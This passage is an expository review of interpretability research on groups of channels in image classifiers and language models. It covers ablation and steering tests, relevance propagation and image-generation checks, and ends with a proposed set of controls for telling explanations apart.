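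A group's picture is the pooled set of its members' patches, which the language model GPT-4o can then label. A patch in this set may activate one member strongly and the others hardly at all. To check whether a new photograph activates the members together, Cao and colleagues divide each member's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean. They use only the five members closest to the group's centre to limit the influence of outliers.

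### Comparisons with random sets of channels

Cao and colleagues tested the core channels of ResNet50 and GoogLeNet in two ways. In the first test, they removed a set of channels $S$ and looked up the target's top 50 patches again. If $V$ is the original collection of patches and $V^{S}$ the new one, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{|V^{S}\cap V|}{|V|}.$$

If 40 of the 50 patches drop out, the loss is 10/50 = 0.2. A low loss means the removed channels largely determined what the target responds to.

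For each of 50 targets, Cao and colleagues compared core sets of 10, 30 and 50 channels with 100 random sets of the same size, for 15,000 comparisons per layer. The core sets had lower loss on average in every layer tested, and the few random sets that did better were only slightly ahead. They conclude that their selection is near-optimal, but a layer of 512 channels contains about $3\times10^{20}$ sets of ten, and 100 random draws will hardly ever include a good one.

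They also compared the core channels with a sensible baseline, the 16 channels with the largest weights to the target. On average, the core channels' loss was lower by 0.082 in ResNet50 (about four patches out of 50) and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet (less than one patch out of 50).

The second test measured accuracy for 50 random classes. Switching off the core channels always reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of random ones. At GoogLeNet's layer 5a, it cut accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random channels had little effect. Cao and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the core channels and setting the others to zero. The network stayed much more accurate with the core channels than with random ones, although results were less stable with 4 or 8 core channels per target than with 16. Adding 50% more channels made almost no difference to ResNet50. In GoogLeNet,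 it helped only at layer 5b, where performance rose by 25%.

Keeping only a class's channels is the less trustworthy half of this test. If the accuracy refers to photographs of that class, as the set-up suggests, it can rise simply because the evidence for rival classes has been removed. For example, a photograph of a bee that scores 8 for "bee" and 9 for "fly" counts as an error. With only the bee's core channels left, the scores might be 7 and 2, and the answer would be right. Running the same reduced network on photographs of flies would show whether it can still tell them from bees or simply answers "bee" every time.

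Cao and colleagues also tested whether the scores of individual channels predict the effect of removing several at once. The correlation between score and loss was above 0.6 for single channels in both networks, but it weakened as the sets grew towards 50 channels. Adding up individual scores therefore predicts the effect of removing large groups less well, presumably because the channels' effects depend on one another.

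### Petals and green backgrounds in the class "bee"

Earlier researchers had captioned the photographs that ResNet50 labels as bees, found that the captions often mentioned flower petals, and concluded that petals bias the network towards "bee". Cao and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show that petals cause the answer. In the block of the network that the PyTorch library calls layer4.2, they found three groups, one showing patches of pink petals, one green backgrounds and one bees. Most photographs that the network had wrongly labelled as bees scored high for petals and green background. Switching off either group changed the probabilities drastically, and the answer was no longer "bee", whereas switching off random channels changed almost nothing.

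The group names were tested by finding the images whose bee score fell most when a group was switched off. These images showed petals for the petal group and green backgrounds for the green group.

This is less independent than it looks, because layer4.2 is the last block of ResNet50. After it, the network only averages each channel over all positions and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Switching off a group at the block's output thus lowers the bee score by exactly the group's weighted average activation:

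$$\Delta Y=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{group}}w_c\,\bar A_c .$$

The images with the largest drop are the ones where the group's weighted activation was highest. They would show petals whether the right name for the group was "petals" or "pink". For the same reason, ablation in this layer gives the same number as activation times gradient. Cao and colleagues report that switching the groups off had the same effect in other layers and for other classes. This result is more valuable because the outcome in earlier layers doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

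Switching off the groups found by a rival method, NeuCEPT, had no effect on the probabilities for the classes "bald eagle" and "great white shark", while switching off NeurFlow's smaller groups changed them substantially. For the class "bee", switching off either method's groups changed the answer.

### Selecting by relevance without an intervention

Bhati, Neha and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also select neurons by their contribution to the output, but their method stops at a picture. It starts from one class score of VGG16 and passes relevance back layer by layer, as VITAL does. If $a_j$ is a neuron's activation and $w_{jk}$ its weight to neuron $k$ in the next layer, its relevance is

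$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_i a_iw_{ik}}\,R_k .$$

A neuron with a relevance of 6 that receives contributions of 3 and 1 passes 4.5 and 1.5 down to the neurons that made them. The software connects relevant neurons across layers into paths and keeps a few paths, five in the examples. In the layer being drawn, it sets all neurons outside these paths to zero and projects the remaining ones back to the pixels with a deconvolutional network. This affects only the drawing. The classifier never runs without the zeroed neurons, so the picture can't show whether its answer depends on them.

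The description of the selection step also contradicts itself. The rule in the text keeps neurons whose contribution is above a threshold (the mean contribution minus one standard deviation) and sets the others to zero, but the pseudo-code does the opposite. With contributions of 1, 5, 6 and 8, the threshold is about 2.5, so the rule in the text keeps the last three neurons, while the pseudo-code keeps only the first.

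In the worked example, an imaginary researcher studies a photograph of a castle. The heat maps mark the towers, walls and windows, and Bhati and colleagues take this as an explanation of the network's decision. They don't compare the results with random paths. Five random paths through active neurons might well highlight the castle too, since it fills much of the picture.

### The counterpart in language models

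In a language model, an activation map runs over the tokens of a text instead of the cells of an image. Each layer's MLP has thousands of channels, and the activations of one channel at successive tokens form a one-dimensional map. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put these activations in a table with one row per channel and one column per token. They then factorise it, much as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does for a photograph:

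$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group of channels with their weights. The matching row of $Y$ shows how strongly the group is active at each token, like the heat map of an image group. The factorisation is semi-non-negative because only $Y$ must avoid negative numbers. $Z$ may contain them, since activations in these models are often negative. After each fitting step, the software keeps only the 1% of entries in each column of $Z$ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, so each group has relatively few channels.

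To name a group, researchers read the tokens where its row of $Y$ is highest. One group in the language model Llama 3.1 was most active on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about historical documents. To check such names, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five sentences that fit each name and five that did not. Over 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the others.

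The intervention test is steering. The model receives the words "I think that" and continues the sentence while the researchers amplify one group. They tried seven strengths, defined by how far the model's predictions moved from normal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They also tried reversing the sign, because some groups suppress a concept. With eight continuations per setting, this gave 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 texts per group. GPT-4o-mini rated each for how well it expressed the concept ($c$) and how fluent it was ($f$), both from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

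$$\frac{2cf}{c+f},$$

so a text that repeats one word endlessly, with $c=2$ and $f=0$, scores zero. In a check on 50 examples, the model's ratings agreed well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.8).

Shafran and colleagues compared their groups with sparse autoencoders and with difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. The factorised groups steered better than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues overstate the second result in their abstract, where they claim to outperform both methods. The abstract is unchanged in the version published at the ACL conference in 2026.

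The scores are low in absolute terms. For Llama 3.1, the average combined score (out of 2) was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23. With steering in early layers, the text often expressed the concept but was less fluent, because a change there passes through the whole network.

The comparison has other limits. All the groups came from 200 sentences about 20 concepts, and the researchers report that small autoencoders trained on the same sentences were unstable. The larger, publicly released autoencoders don't have that problem. For later layers, each group was named after the words it promotes, so the test partly checks whether amplifying a group produces the words it was named after.

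### Groups that share a core

A smaller experiment with GPT-2 gives clearer evidence. Shafran and colleagues found one group for each day of the week, and the seven groups shared some channels. They amplified the shared channels and, separately, the channels unique to one day, and measured the change in the model's score for each day as the next word. The last column below averages their figures for the other six days.

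| Channels amplified | Change for that day | Average change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 |

Amplifying the shared channels raised all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying each of the seven day groups raised the day it was named for more than any other. If amplification merely scrambled the output, all seven groups would match their names about once in 800,000 attempts ($7^7$ = 823,543). Each name implied a different result, so the experiment supports the names as well as the claim that the groups matter.

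Shafran and colleagues then tested whether this kind of hierarchy is common. They factorised the groups again to obtain broader ones, amplified each group separately and listed the words it promoted most. In Llama 3.1, the broad groups promoted 46% of the words promoted by their narrower groups, compared with 5% for randomly paired groups. In another model, Gemma 2, the figures were 37% and 0%.

### Testing a name on generated images

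Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, change the input instead of the network. They guess what feature a channel detects, generate new pictures of that feature and check whether the pictures activate the channel. The method handles one channel at a time, mainly in a network's penultimate layer, but an analyst could apply the same test to a group's combined score.

The software first leaves out channels without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each remaining channel, it takes the 20 photographs with the highest activations, crops out the most active region of each and clusters the crops, so that a channel that responds to both cats and cars can get two descriptions. For each cluster, CLIP chooses the two best-fitting phrases from a fixed list. An image generator then draws pictures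 for each phrase. A phrase's activation rate is the share of its pictures that activate the channel more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

For channel 162 of ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both phrases came from photographs that strongly activated the channel.

In ResNet50, the average rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method tested. But Ji and colleagues discard every phrase whose rate is below the average and then compute the average again. If four phrases have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Dropping the last two raises it to 0.85, although no phrase has improved. Without the verification step, the method scored 72.87%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 57.91%. This is still a clear improvement, though some of it may come from leaving out the channels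 that are hardest to describe.

Verification helps an analyst by removing bad names, even if it inflates the average. But it depends on the generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which the generator draws quite differently, the rate was 75.45%, compared with 43.16% for CLIP-Dissect.

A high rate shows that pictures of the concept are enough to activate the channel, but not which part of the pictures activates it. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" probably contain dogs, and the channel might respond to the dogs. Also generating pictures of smooth-haired dogs and curly wigs would help show whether it responds to dogs or to curls.

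Ji and colleagues also switched off single channels. When they switched off channel 39 of ResNet50, which responds to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives. This is consistent with the label "cats' eyes", but switching off a channel for cats' ears would probably cause a similar loss.

### Amplifying the groups that match a question

*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of directions from a sparse autoencoder to improve how vision-language models answer written questions about images. Another AI model names each direction based on the image patches that activate it most, and the software sorts the directions into 64 groups by the similarity of their names. Directions can therefore share a group even if they are never active together.

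For each question, a small trained network called a router picks the relevant groups. The system adds up each group's activations at every patch, then feeds the group's part of the signal back into the patches with the highest totals. In a later layer, it weakens the directions along which the patches vary most so that they don't obscure weaker details.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, rose from 78.5% to 81.6%. Most of the gain came from questions about distance, where accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.7%. LLaVA-1.6-7B's overall accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.7%. It rose by 12.1 points on spatial relations but fell by 8.3 points on counting. On medical images, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to a lack of medical concepts in the groups.

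They also repeated the experiment with directions assigned to groups at random:

| Version, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CV-Bench | Multi-view questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5 | 55.6 |
| Random groups amplified | 78.6 | 55.6 |
| Named groups amplified | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| Weakening step only | 78.6 | 55.6 |
| Named groups and weakening step | 81.6 | 63.9 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the directions are grouped, so comparing them best isolates the effect of grouping. Using meaningful groups raised the CV-Bench score by 2.3 points. The 8.3-point gain on multi-view questions, which come from another benchmark, appeared only when both steps were active, so it can't be attributed to the groups alone.

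Even the clean comparison is weakened by how the router is trained. It learns which groups a question needs from labels based on descriptions of the groups. A random mixture of directions has no sensible description, so the router probably had little to learn from. The control shows that sorting directions by name helps the router find useful ones, but not that the original model treats each group as a unit.

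### Why a changed answer is ambiguous

If switching off the petal group removes the answer "bee", the network may have used petals as evidence, or zero may have been an abnormal value for the group. For example, a later unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(10-g)$, where the group's activation $g$ lies between 8 and 12 on all ordinary photographs. The unit's activation never exceeds 2 on those photographs, but setting $g$ to zero raises it to 10. The answer may then change because the later layers are receiving activations that no ordinary photograph produces. With ReLU, zero is a normal value for many single channels, but 16 channels may never all be zero at every position at once. Keeping a few channels and switching off the rest of the layer moves the activations even further from normal.

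A result of no change is also ambiguous, because another group may supply the same evidence. Suppose a later unit adds up the evidence for wheels from groups $P$ and $Q$, with its output capped at 1. If each group supplies 1, removing either leaves the unit at 1, and only removing both brings it to zero. An analyst who tested one group at a time would wrongly conclude that neither $P$ nor $Q$ matters. Such redundancy may explain why switching off single features of the aircraft classifier described earlier never changed its answer.

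Even a real effect on the network's output doesn't show that a group has been named correctly. A group that responds to pink and a group that responds to petals could both support "bee", and switching off either would lower the bee score on the same photographs.

### A control that separates the explanations

The analyst chooses and names the group first, then tests it on held-out photographs. In the bee example, these would be photographs of pink flowers, with no bee, that the network still labels "bee". The measurements come from a layer before layer4.2, one where the weights don't fix the result in advance.

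Each random group should match the petal group in size and have a similar total activation on the test photographs. If 16 petal channels have an average activation of 5 and 16 random channels an average of 0.5, switching off the petal channels removes ten times as much activation. Cao and colleagues matched their sets only by number. If the analyst draws 99 matched groups and the petal group still has the largest effect, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 100. For amplification, the analyst can instead match the strengths by KL divergence, as Shafran and colleagues did when they compared methods.

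To avoid abnormal values, the analyst repeats the experiment, replacing the group's activations with those from a photograph without petals instead of zeros. All other channels keep their own activations. The group really produces these replacement values, but their combination with the other channels may still be unusual. Applying the same replacement to the random groups shows how much disruption that combination causes.

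The last test changes the photograph and leaves the network alone. Recolouring the petals from pink to white should hardly affect a petal detector but should silence a detector of pink. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Petal group set to zero | Petal group given values from a photograph without petals | Matched random groups set to zero | Group's activation after recolouring |
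|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses petals | bee score falls | bee score falls | little change | little change |
| The network uses pink | bee score falls | bee score falls | little change | falls |
| Abnormal values disrupt the network | bee score falls | little change | bee score falls | no prediction |
| Another group also carries the petal evidence | little change | little change | little change | little change |

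The fourth pattern would also appear if the network didn't use petals. To tell these cases apart, the analyst finds other groups that are active on the same petals and switches each off alone, then together with the original group. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each group was compensating for the loss of the other. The analyst must also run this test on the random groups, in pairs of the same size, because removing twice as many channels is itself more disruptive.
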